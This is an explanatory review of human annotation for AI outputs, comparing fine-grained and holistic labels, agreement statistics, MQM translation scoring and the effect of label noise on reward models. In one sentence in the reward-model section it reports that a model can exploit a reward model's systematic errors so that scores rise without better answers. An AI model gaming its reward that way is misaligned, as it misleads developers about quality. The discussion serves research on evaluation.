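# Fine-Grained and Holistic Human Labels: Annotator Agreement, Cost and Reliability

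## Kinds of human label and how agreement is measured

Human labels are judgments that people, called annotators, make about an AI system's outputs, such as that a sentence is false, that an answer deserves four points out of five, or that one translation is better than another. Developers use these labels to compare systems and to train them. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict the annotators' judgments, and the main model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

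A holistic label is one judgment of a whole output or of a pair of outputs. A fine-grained label is a judgment of one part or one quality of an output. Fine-grained labels carry more detail, but researchers disagree about whether they are more reliable. Some hold that annotators agree better when the question is narrow and specific. Others think narrow questions only shift the disagreement to where an error begins and what to call it. Still others think people judge best when they compare two whole outputs.

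### One answer under each kind of label

Suppose a user asks who first walked on the Moon, and when, and a model answers:

> Neil Armstrong first walked on the Moon in July 1969. He flew there on Apollo 12 with Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins. Collins stayed in orbit.

The mission was Apollo 11. Everything else is right.

| Kind of label | What an annotator might record |
| --- | --- |
| Span marking | Highlights "Apollo 12"; category: factual error; severity: major |
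| Unit judgments | Sentence 1 correct, sentence 2 incorrect, sentence 3 correct |
| Attribute ratings | Correctness 3 of 5, relevance 4 of 5, coherence 5 of 5 |
| Rubric | Names Armstrong: yes. Gives the year: yes. Makes no false statement: no. Total: 2 of 3 |
| Written feedback | "Right man, right date, but it was Apollo 11. Nobody asked about Collins." |
| Overall score | 70 of 100 |
| Pairwise comparison | Slightly prefers a rival answer that reads "Neil Armstrong, in July 1969" |

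In span marking, annotators find a fault and decide where it starts and stops. Unit judgments don't require the second decision because the text has already been divided into sentences or clauses. Attribute ratings cover the whole answer, but only one quality at a time. A rubric is a list of criteria written in advance, with a separate score for each and a total. The holistic labels here are the overall score and the pairwise comparison. Written feedback can be fine-grained or holistic, depending on what the annotator writes about.

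Machine translation has standard methods for span marking. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), expert annotators highlight each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. A formula based mainly on severity then turns the marks into a score. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes MQM as the state of the art. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a lighter method, annotators mark error spans and severities but not categories, and add an overall score from 0 to 100.

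Many projects collect several kinds of label in one sitting. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read pairs of long answers from a Llama model. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list of 39, and could add comments. They then chose the better answer and briefly explained why.

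### Fineness and the side-by-side view

It is tempting to put fine-grained labels at one end of a scale and comparisons at the other. But how finely an annotator judges an output is one choice, and whether the annotator sees it alone or beside another output is a different one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists them as separate attributes of feedback, "granularity" and "arity". *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also has one dimension for absolute versus relative feedback and another for feedback on whole instances versus features. The choices combine freely:

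| | Output seen alone | Output seen beside another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged as a whole | Overall score | Pairwise comparison |
| Judged finely | Span marking on one translation | Span marking on two translations at once |

According to the survey, an annotator who sees only one output has nothing to compare it with, and so must apply a consistent standard from item to item. A second output provides a comparison, though ranking many outputs at once is harder. Judging a large piece of behavior gives the annotator more context, but the learning algorithm then has to determine which part led to the judgment (the credit assignment problem). Judgments of small pieces are easier to learn from but more tedious to give.

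Comparing pairwise judgment with ordinary span marking changes two things at once, whether annotators mark errors and how many translations they see, so the result cannot show which change mattered. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by testing three of the four combinations. The same professional translators judged the same translations using MQM on one translation at a time, using MQM on two side by side, and by picking the better of two without marking errors. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) keeps span marking constant and varies only the number of translations on screen, from one to four.

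Some designs fall between these categories. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built for training reward models, annotators scored each answer on five attributes. But they rated two answers to the same prompt one after the other, because the designers had found that this gave better calibrated scores. The ratings are nominally absolute, but annotators made them with a competing answer fresh in mind.

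### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which different annotators give the same label to the same item. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators match. It is easy to understand, but *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives two reasons why its values are hard to compare. First, chance agreement depends on the number of categories. Two annotators who pick at random match half the time with two categories, but only a third of the time with three. Second, chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. If 95% of items belong to one of two categories, two annotators guessing in those proportions will match on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²), so a raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than guessing.

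Chance-corrected coefficients deal with this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the annotators achieved:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and negative values are worse than chance. The coefficients differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, multiplies the share of items that one annotator put in each category by the share that the other put there, then adds up the products. Randolph's kappa treats every category as equally likely, so chance agreement is 1 divided by the number of categories. It handles any number of annotators, and Artstein and Poesio discuss the two-annotator version under the name S.

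The difference can be huge. Take 100 sentences. Two annotators both call 88 of them correct and both call 2 wrong. They split on the other 10, five each way. Raw agreement is 90%. Each annotator has called 93 sentences correct and 7 wrong, so for Cohen's kappa the expected agreement is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.8698, and

(0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) ≈ 0.23

For Randolph's kappa the expected agreement is 0.5, and

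(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

Same people, same labels, and one number looks poor while the other looks good.

Both figures are correct. Artstein and Poesio defend the low one because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. When one category dominates, that depends on whether annotators agree on the rare one. Here each annotator labeled 7 sentences as wrong, but only 2 of those were the same. A third annotator who labeled every sentence as correct without reading any would match each of the first two on 93 sentences, which is more often than those two match each other. Cohen's kappa between the third annotator and either of the others would be exactly 0. The 0.23 is therefore more informative for anyone using the labels to find errors.

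Cohen's kappa can be unstable when one label is very common. Expected agreement is then nearly as high as observed agreement, so a few items can change the result substantially. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports two sets of ratings of summary form that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet had a weighted kappa of −0.11. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 400 situations to see whether a user's earlier preference was still valid, and both said yes to all 400. Agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. We can't tell from such data whether the annotators would have recognized an invalid preference.

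In *CQA-EVAL*, a study of physicians judging medical answers, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) chose Randolph's kappa because they thought it captures agreement among experts better than the alternatives. Randolph's kappa is steadier, but adding a label that nobody uses can raise it. If the two annotators of the 100 sentences had a third option, "cannot tell", and neither used it, Randolph's kappa would rise from 0.80 to 0.85, while Cohen's would not change.

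### Ratings on a scale, and more than two annotators

The unweighted kappas count every mismatch equally, which is wrong for a rating scale, where 3 against 4 is a minor disagreement and 0 against 4 is a serious one. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each mismatch by the square of its distance, so on a scale from 0 to 4 a one-point gap counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point gap. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected weighted disagreement. Wang and colleagues used it for HelpSteer2 because it gives larger disagreements more weight.

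Their results also show the skew problem. After they clarified the guidelines and tightened quality control, weighted kappa was 0.706 for helpfulness but only 0.387 for coherence. Coherence may have scored lower because people disagree about what it is, or because the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation for annotators to agree about. Kappa alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

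Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It is also 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and the researcher can choose how far apart any two labels are. It estimates chance from everyone's labels pooled together. For plain categories it is almost equal to Fleiss's kappa, another common measure for groups of annotators. On the 100 sentences, alpha is 0.24.

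A coefficient also depends on the data used to compute it. Song and colleagues reduced every annotation to one of three outcomes (first translation better, tie, second better) and computed alpha on those, which let them compare span marking directly with plain ranking. Their alpha for span marking therefore measures whether the translators' marks led to the same outcome, so two translators could mark entirely different words and still agree perfectly.

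Agreement coefficients from different studies cannot be compared without knowing the formula, the number of categories and how common each label is. The physicians in CQA-EVAL reached 0.90 on the correctness of single sentences, and the HelpSteer2 annotators reached 0.715 on the correctness of whole answers. These figures do not show that agreement is higher on sentences, because the first is Randolph's kappa after Bologna and colleagues had collapsed a five-point scale to three points, and the second is quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa on all five points. Filtering out disagreements also raises agreement by construction. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three closest together, and they and their vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

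There is no accepted threshold for adequate agreement either. Artstein and Poesio call deciding on an adequate level "little more than a black art". On a scale common in medicine, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 is moderate and generally adequate. Content analysts, who code texts for research, tend to want at least 0.8 and allow only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8.

### Agreement on spans

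Spans need different treatment, because there is no fixed list of items to agree on. One could treat each word as an item, but nearly every word is one that both annotators left unmarked, and raw agreement would be close to 100% whatever they did. The usual measure is therefore F1, which ignores text that both left alone:

2 × (amount both marked) / (amount the first marked + amount the second marked)

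Suppose two annotators catch the same error in the Moon answer, but one highlights "12" and the other highlights "on Apollo 12". Their F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.50 if we count words and 2 × 2 / (2 + 12) = 0.29 if we count characters, including spaces. Riley and colleagues use the character version and give half credit for characters that both annotators mark but with different severities.

F1 is very close to Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, when annotators make short marks in a long text. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) explains why, using the example of radiologists, who report the lesions they find but do not list every healthy spot. If the number of spots that both readers leave unreported grows without limit, and everything else stays fixed, kappa rises toward the value given by the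 F1 formula. This is a reason to see F1 differently from *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical comparison of agreement statistics that treats about 0.5 as F1's neutral point, where kappa's would be 0. When marks are large, however, F1 is no longer close to kappa, and two annotators who each highlight a random half of the words would get an F1 of about 0.5 by chance. The highlights that CH-Wang and colleagues collected averaged roughly 80 words, so chance overlap is a concern with data of that kind.

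The radiology data also show how much the size of the unit matters. Two radiologists read full-body scans of 84 children. They agreed on 173 lesions, and another 76 were reported by only one of them, which gives an agreement of 2 × 173 / (2 × 173 + 76) = 0.82. When Carpentier and colleagues asked only whether each child had any lesion, kappa on the same readings was 0.92, because disagreements smaller than the unit no longer counted. A holistic label can look more reliable than a fine-grained one for this reason alone.

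A mismatch between marked spans is also weaker evidence of disagreement than a mismatch between scores. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on which answer was better (Fleiss's kappa 0.47) and negligible agreement on exact spans and the reasons for them. But they had not asked annotators to mark every good and bad passage. An annotator who skipped a passage might well have agreed with another annotator's mark on it, and two marks on the same fault may overlap only partly.

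| Measure | Suited to | Value for the 100 sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percent agreement | A first look, always with the share of each label | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators, unordered categories | 0.23 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | Two annotators, points on a scale | 0.23 (same as Cohen's when there are only two categories) |
| Randolph's kappa | Any number of annotators, where no category should count as likelier in advance | 0.80 |
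| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, gaps in the data, any kind of label | 0.24 |
| F1 | Spans, or any task where annotators report only what they find | 0.29 (on "wrong") |

### Agreeing with oneself, and being right

Intra-annotator agreement is how often an annotator gives an item the same label on seeing it again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants chose between pairs of answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, where random choice would give 50%. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The sample is small, but the result limits how much agreement to expect between different people, because two annotators cannot, on average, match each other more often than they match themselves,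 provided that the repeats are fresh judgments.

Riley and colleagues tested span marking by giving translators finished sets of error marks to revise, without saying whose they were. In Chinese–English, translators kept 81% of their own earlier marks and 62% of a colleague's. In English–German, they kept 83% and 67%. This is an easier test than marking a clean text twice, because the old marks were on the screen. The gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone, because it shows that part of the disagreement between annotators comes from lasting differences between people, not just inattention on the day.

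Validity is the separate question of whether a label measures the quality it is meant to measure. If two annotators both believe that Armstrong flew on Apollo 12, they will both call the second sentence correct, and they will agree perfectly even though they are wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare this to two witnesses who share a prejudice. High agreement therefore does not establish validity, but low agreement casts doubt on it, because annotators who contradict each other cannot all be right about a matter of fact.

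It is less clear what it would mean for a preference label to be correct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions of the standard method: each person has a preference about the response, the annotation task captures it, and pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. Any of these assumptions can be false. For example, an annotator with no preference between two near-identical answers will still click one of them, and that click is recorded in the same way as a firm preference.

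### Why reward models need consistent labels

Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

The fitted difference in reward is about 2.2 if annotators choose A nine times in ten, and about 0.4 if they choose it six times in ten. Random disagreement therefore shrinks the gap between good and bad answers, but the good answers still score higher, and enough data can offset much of this effect. According to theoretical work by Im and Li, cited in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), moderate noise need not prevent learning if the data are well structured.

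Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Artstein and Poesio report simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models generalized well from very noisy labels if the noise had no pattern to learn, but did badly on labels with high agreement if the few disagreements were systematic. When a reward model learns such a pattern, the model trained on its scores learns to exploit its mistakes, and the scores rise without the answers getting better, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes. An agreement coefficient does not show whether a dataset's noise is random or systematic.

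The practical evidence favors consistent labels, though not conclusively. Wang and colleagues used one annotator per answer in HelpSteer but at least three in HelpSteer2, because early trials suggested that agreement was crucial for training. A Llama 3 70B reward model trained on the new data picked the better answer 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 66.1% when trained on the old data. But the prompts and answers had also changed. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) isolates the effect better. Its method estimates each annotator's reliability and uses the estimates during training, which improved the resulting models on both datasets tested.

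## The case that finer labels are more consistent

Advocates of fine-grained labels argue that a whole-output score combines several decisions into one number. An annotator who gives a long summary 70 out of 100 has found some faults, decided how much each one matters, and turned those judgments into a score. Another annotator can notice the same faults and give the summary 50. An annotator who only has to say whether one clause is true makes a single decision, and a formula then combines each annotator's answers in the same way.

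### Narrow questions and private weights

The idea predates language models. *QAPyramid* (2024) describes the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004. Experts break a reference summary into small units of content, and annotators then mark each unit as present or absent in another summary. The experts write the units only once, because the same units can be used to check any number of summaries.

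Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tried a version of this on news summaries. They wrote the units themselves, each built around a single fact, and annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked which facts were present. Krippendorff's alpha on the single facts was 0.75. Annotators from the same pool also scored whole summaries from 1 to 5, with an alpha of 0.27 for how closely a summary matched the reference and 0.22 for how well it covered the article's important points. The 0.27 is the better comparison, since annotators looked at the same two texts in both tasks. But part of the gap arises because Liu and colleagues had already decided what counted as one fact, so the annotators didn't have to make that judgment.

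Their data also contain direct evidence of private weighing. Annotators scored the summaries again without seeing the article, based only on how much they liked them. In a check on four annotators, a person's coverage scores correlated at 0.40 with their own liking scores, but only at 0.19 with the other annotators' coverage scores. Coverage was supposed to be judged against the article, yet personal taste predicted the scores better than other annotators' judgments did. Much of that taste was for length, since coverage scores correlated at 0.88 with summary length across systems. The four-person check used only about 20 examples, which is a tiny sample, but the result fits the argument.

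### Averaging many small verdicts

Annotators also make mistakes, such as misreading a clause or overlooking a sentence in the source. One mistake can change a whole-output score by a lot, but a mistake on one of n verdicts changes their average by at most 1/n, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

How much this helps depends on whether the slips are independent. Let σ² be the variance of an annotator's error on one clause, and ρ the correlation between that annotator's errors on any two clauses of the same text. The variance of the average error is then

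σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from adding up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by n². With ρ = 0 it reduces to σ²/n, so 25 verdicts cut the standard deviation to a fifth. With ρ = 1 there is no gain at all, because the annotator is in effect repeating one mistake. For anything in between, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many clauses there are. The table gives the standard deviation of the average as a share of the standard deviation of one verdict:

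| Correlation between slips | 5 clauses | 25 clauses | 100 clauses | Lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit by 25 clauses. Some correlation is hard to avoid, because an annotator who confuses two characters in a story will misjudge every clause about either of them, and one who rejects whatever the source doesn't state outright will score everything low.

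Errors that several annotators share are worse, because adding people doesn't cancel them either. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues found in *STORYSUMM* that multiple annotators can agree that a story summary is faithful while missing errors that are obvious once someone points them out. A study that measures only the spread between annotators cannot detect such errors.

### Clause verdicts against whole-summary scores

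*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study for this view. It surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found 44 that included a human evaluation of them. In 37 of these, annotators judged the whole summary at once, and no paper justified its choice between whole and finer judgments.

The experiment used 120 summaries, averaging a little over 200 words. Some were of science fiction stories, from a dataset called SQuALITY, and others of biomedical articles from PubMed. People had written some of them and language models the rest. The only quality at issue was faithfulness, meaning whether the source text supports the summary's claims. Three annotators scored each summary as a whole. Three others said yes or no to each clause, and the percentage of yeses became the summary's score. Krishna and colleagues then computed the standard deviation of the three scores for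 each summary, on a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Whole-summary scores | Clause verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, with copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

The average spread nearly halved, roughly what averaging three holistic annotators would achieve if their errors were independent. Both methods also ranked the systems in the same order, which suggests that the clause verdicts still measured the same thing as the holistic ratings. This is a fairly weak test, though, because each dataset had only two models and a set of human writers to rank.

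The gain was smallest in the third row, where Krishna and colleagues had stopped the models from copying runs of six words from the article, so annotators could less often find a clause nearly word for word in the source. The clause verdicts were also less consistent on PubMed, where all three annotators agreed on 74% of clauses (Fleiss's kappa 0.53), compared with 82% of story clauses (0.74).

These figures allow a rough estimate of ρ for the stories. When three annotators split two to one, the variance of their verdicts is 1/3, so splits on 18% of clauses give an average variance of 0.06. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a 24-word summary contains two or three clauses, so a 227-word story summary would contain about 24. If slips were independent, the spread would be √(0.06/24) = 0.05, or 5 points. The actual spread was 6.8 points, which fits a correlation between 0.04 and 0.08, depending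 on which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation they used. The slips were therefore nearly independent, and averaging removed much of the spread that it could. But on these assumptions, the spread would never fall much below 5 points, however long the summaries were.

Narrow questions did not always produce agreement. Krishna and colleagues first tried the clause task on Mechanical Turk, using clauses in which they had planted errors. Annotators there got 62% right, when guessing would get 50%, and their kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience got 90% right, with a kappa of 0.71. Liu and colleagues' annotators also came from Mechanical Turk, and they agreed well. Both tasks had yes-or-no answers, but Liu's annotators were looking for a fact in a news summary of about 70 words, while Krishna's were checking a clause against a story of 5,000 words.

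The results also cover only faithfulness. In the clinical study by Bologna and colleagues, finer labels reliably improved agreement on correctness but not on how well an answer communicated risks.

### Does a smaller spread mean better agreement?

A smaller spread between annotators' scores does not necessarily mean that they agree more, because averages of yes/no verdicts tend to bunch together. A summary with two serious falsehoods among 25 clauses scores 92 under the clause method, while an annotator scoring the whole might well give it 50. If the clause method puts most summaries between 80 and 100, annotators' scores will look close whether or not they agree about the clauses. Dividing every score by two would also halve the spread without improving agreement.

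The spread between annotators has to be compared with the real differences between summaries. *SQuALITY* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports those differences for the whole-summary scores on the stories. Mean correctness was 34.8 for one model, 45.4 for the other and 94.1 for human writers, with standard deviations across questions of 16.9, 15.8 and 5.5. The 18.5-point spread between annotators is larger than the gap between the two models, and larger than the variation among either model's summaries. One annotator's score is therefore very weak evidence of which of two machine summaries is more faithful.

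The clause method cut that spread to 37% (6.8/18.5). It is a net improvement if it preserves more than 37% of the differences between summaries. For the 59-point gap between human writers and the weaker model, that means keeping at least 22 points, which seems likely. On PubMed with copying blocked, the spread only fell to 79%, so shrinking the differences between summaries by just over a fifth would cancel the gain. The rating scale may also have inflated the spread for whole summaries on PubMed. Annotators there chose a number from 0 to 5, so one step was worth 20 points out of 100, and ratings of 4, 4 and 3 have a standard deviation of 9 points with the population formula or 12 with the sample formula.

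The story comparison also has a problem because its two kinds of label came from different groups of annotators. Krishna and colleagues took the whole-summary scores from the earlier SQuALITY study, whose annotators were writers who had produced summaries for the dataset. These writers saw three summaries at once, rated each from 1 to 100, and highlighted errors to help them judge correctness. Their spread was the largest in the table, even though one would expect the highlighting and the side-by-side view to bring them closer together. The clause annotators had passed a screening test on the clause task itself, which three of the nine candidates failed, so some of the improvement on the stories could come from that selection. This is less of a concern for the PubMed comparison, because the annotators who scored whole summaries there had extensive experience of reading research papers.

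The clause annotators also had automatic highlights in the source text to guide them, but these probably don't explain the result, because in a separate test kappa was 0.64 with the highlights and 0.71 without them.

Krishna and colleagues have a good reply to the worry about a compressed scale. They measured how well each set of human scores correlated with automatic metrics, such as the number of words a summary shares with a reference. To get a 95% confidence interval, they repeatedly drew three annotators at random for each summary from the original three, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlation. A Pearson correlation doesn't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor, so compression of that kind cannot narrow the interval. On PubMed, the average uncertainty still fell from 0.35 to 0.15 with finer labels.

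The reply is limited because only the annotators varied in this procedure, so the intervals don't show what would happen with other summaries. The correlations on SQuALITY also mostly reflect the large difference between human-written and machine-written summaries. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (2023) recalculated the correlation for one word-overlap metric on the SQuALITY scores without the human-written summaries, and it fell from 0.6 to −0.33. A narrow interval around the 0.6 would mean that annotators reliably tell good human writing from weak machine writing. Developers usually need to know which of two similar models is better, which is harder to judge.

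The alphas from Liu and colleagues are stronger evidence. Compressing the scale doesn't raise alpha, because observed and expected disagreement shrink together. The rise from 0.27 to 0.75 is too large to attribute to the scale, although the researchers in that study had supplied the facts to check.

### Judging only some of the clauses

Long summaries have many clauses to judge, so Krishna and colleagues resampled their existing verdicts to test how scores would change if each annotator judged only a random half of the clauses. Kendall's correlation between the half-workload scores and the full scores had a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.89, and their headline figure of 0.89 is the top of that range. Kendall's correlation compares the order of every pair of summaries. Leaving ties aside, 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs kept their order, and 0.78 means that 89% did.

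Some of this correlation is automatic, because the half is part of the whole it is compared with. The spread between annotators also rose by 30% to 40%, but not necessarily from disagreement alone, since annotators with different halves can also differ because they were looking at different clauses. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, the PubMed scores were less consistent than whole-summary ratings. On the stories, the clause verdicts were more consistent than whole-summary ratings at every fraction tested.

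Sampling works because these summaries were full of errors. If a summary has one false clause, an annotator who sees half the clauses will miss it half the time, and Krishna and colleagues warn that the method may fail on summaries with very few errors. Current models are much better than the ones they tested, so this matters more now than it did in 2023. Judging half the clauses also takes more than half the time, because the time saved is mostly on the quicker, later clauses. In a timing test on the stories, annotators took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses, because they were still getting to know the text, and 41 seconds per clause overall.

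### Sentence-level labels for training

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected labels to train a model, whereas Krishna and colleagues wanted to evaluate summaries. A model answered factual questions using a set of Wikipedia passages, and the same annotators labelled its answers in both a fine-grained and a holistic task. In the fine-grained task, they marked each error in an answer with its type, noted missing information and wrote a corrected version. In the holistic task, they compared four answers to a question pair by pair, with ties allowed.

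Two annotators labeled each of 300 examples in the fine-grained task. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed much better on which parts of an answer contained one. The last column below is a rough chance correction, based on how common each label was in the wider dataset:

| Question | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this part of a sentence irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | 83% | 0.66 |
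| Does this sentence contain a wrong or unverifiable fact? | 92% | 0.8 at most |
| Is the whole answer missing information? | 85% | 0.60 |

The figure for facts is an upper limit because the published label counts leave out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance or a similar problem. Counting them would make factual errors a smaller share of the total and raise chance agreement. The completeness question asks about only one quality but covers the whole answer, and agreement on it was not much lower than on the others. Narrowing what a question asks about may therefore matter more than narrowing how much text it covers.

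Wu and colleagues report higher agreement on each of these questions than on the pairwise comparisons, and attribute it to the more concrete definitions. This supports the case for finer labels, but less strongly if the comparison is between raw percentages, because guessing produces more matches on a yes/no question than on a comparison with ties. In the coding of papers for *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of human evaluation methods, for example, coders matched the lead authors on 81% of yes/no questions and 69% of multiple-choice ones, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was nearly the same, at 0.51 and 0.52.

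Wu and colleagues also cite the accuracy of their reward models as a sign that holistic judgments are more ambiguous. The model trained on preferences picked the better answer 57.2% of the time, while the one trained on completeness was right in 70.9% of its comparisons, with fewer than half as many training pairs. But Wu and colleagues generated the completeness comparisons from the corrected answers with a formula, instead of having annotators make them directly. A formula is more consistent than a person, so its output is probably easier to learn.

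Either task took annotators about six minutes per question, which Wu and colleagues cite as evidence that fine-grained feedback costs no more than holistic feedback. In that time, however, annotators marked up one answer and wrote a correction in the fine-grained task, while in the holistic task they made six comparisons among four answers.

The agreement figures for sentences and parts of sentences also depend on how Wu and colleagues processed the annotators' highlights afterwards. They divided the answers at sentence ends, commas and semicolons, and counted a piece as faulty if any highlight of the relevant type touched it. Two annotators who highlighted different words in the same sentence therefore count as agreeing. Wu and colleagues chose these units because agreement on the exact boundaries of the highlights was so low.

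## The case that finer labels move the noise to boundaries and categories

Wu and colleagues' annotators mostly found the same faulty parts of an answer but disagreed about where those parts started and ended. Critics of fine-grained labels see this as a general problem. An annotator marking errors in a translation has to decide whether a phrase is wrong, where the error starts and ends, what kind of error it is and how serious it is. A second annotator can differ at any of these steps. If two annotators agree 80% of the time at each of the four steps, and the steps are independent, they will produce identical labels only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

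An overall score doesn't avoid all of this, because an annotator still has to notice the errors before scoring. Finer labels add only the later decisions, so it matters how much of the disagreement comes from noticing errors and how much from those decisions.

### One error, two sets of marks

Take a translated sentence of 12 words. One annotator marks words 4 to 6 as an error, and another marks words 5 to 9.

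| Way of counting | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Identical spans | 0 |
| Spans that share at least one word | 1 |
| F1 on words | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa on words | 0.27 |
| Does the sentence contain an error? | Complete |

For F1, the annotators share two words out of three and five marked, which gives 2 × 2 / (3 + 5). For kappa, they treat 8 of the 12 words alike (two that both marked and six that neither did), so observed agreement is 0.667. Expected agreement is (3/12 × 5/12) + (9/12 × 7/12) = 0.542, and

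(0.667 − 0.542) / (1 − 0.542) ≈ 0.27

In a 40-word sentence, the same two marks would give a kappa of 0.45, because kappa rises toward F1 as the unmarked text grows. The last row of the table would still show complete agreement even if one annotator had marked the first two words and the other had marked the last three.

Real disagreements of this kind are often reasonable on both sides. For *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, Lommel, Popović and Burchardt (2014) asked professional translators to mark the shortest span containing each error in machine translations. One Spanish translation said that a student "había sido a Eton" (had been to Eton), where the correct verb was "había ido" (had gone). One translator marked only "sido" and another marked "había sido", probably because the first thought the error was a single word and the second thought it was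 the whole two-word verb.

The same sentence translated "You're" as "Es" (is). An annotator could call this a mistranslation, an omission of the formal pronoun "usted", or a failure of the verb to agree with an unstated "tú". When several categories fit, the guidelines required annotators to choose the first one on the list, but an annotator who saw the phrase as merely awkward might never have considered that category. Only one of the three translators marked the word at all.

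### How MQM turns marks into a score

Lommel and colleagues used an early version of MQM, which began as a general catalogue of translation errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) turned it into the scoring method that translation researchers now commonly use. Annotators read each segment, usually a sentence, in the context of its document and mark at most five errors. A major error is a real translation or grammar mistake, a minor one is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a matter of taste.

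| Mark | Penalty points |
| --- | --- |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Segment too garbled for individual marks | 25 |
| Neutral | 0 |

Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart. A segment with one major error and two minor ones therefore has 7 points, which many papers write as −7 so that higher is better. Freitag and colleagues also dropped a fourth severity, "critical", because they expected annotators to disagree about where major ended and critical began.

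The formula has no term for where a span begins or ends, so boundary disagreements don't affect the score unless one annotator splits an error that another marks as a whole. Categories barely affect it either, apart from punctuation and garbled text. Severity has a larger effect, because the same mistake counts for 1 point if an annotator calls it minor and 5 if they call it major. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found that professional translators often had quite different distributions of MQM scores on the same texts. After inspecting the data by hand, they attributed this mostly to some translators being harsher than others, rather than to anyone doing the task wrongly.

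In the data from Freitag and colleagues, an annotator's differences from the average in separate categories can largely cancel out in the total. One English–German translator gave only 68% of the average penalty for accuracy errors, but 127% for fluency and 123% for everything else, mostly because they often used the label "awkward style". This translator's labels would give a distorted picture of the kinds of mistakes a system makes, even though their total penalty was 90% of the average.

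### Where annotators disagree

Annotators agree less when their labels must match in more detail. Stymne and Ahrenberg (2012), in *On the practice of error analysis for machine translation evaluation*, annotated English–Swedish translations themselves with a very detailed scheme. They agreed on 80% of errors when they distinguished only missing words, extra words, wrong words and wrong order. Adding linguistic classes reduced this to 74%, and adding grammatical subclasses reduced it to 71%. They agreed on 25% when they used every distinction in the scheme, including position and seriousness.

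Those figures come from a second round, after the two annotators had discussed their disagreements and written 23 guidelines. In the first round, agreement was 77% on the four coarse classes and 62% with the grammatical subclasses. The guidelines helped more with the fine distinctions (9 points) than with the coarse ones (3 points), so some of the noise in categories can be removed.

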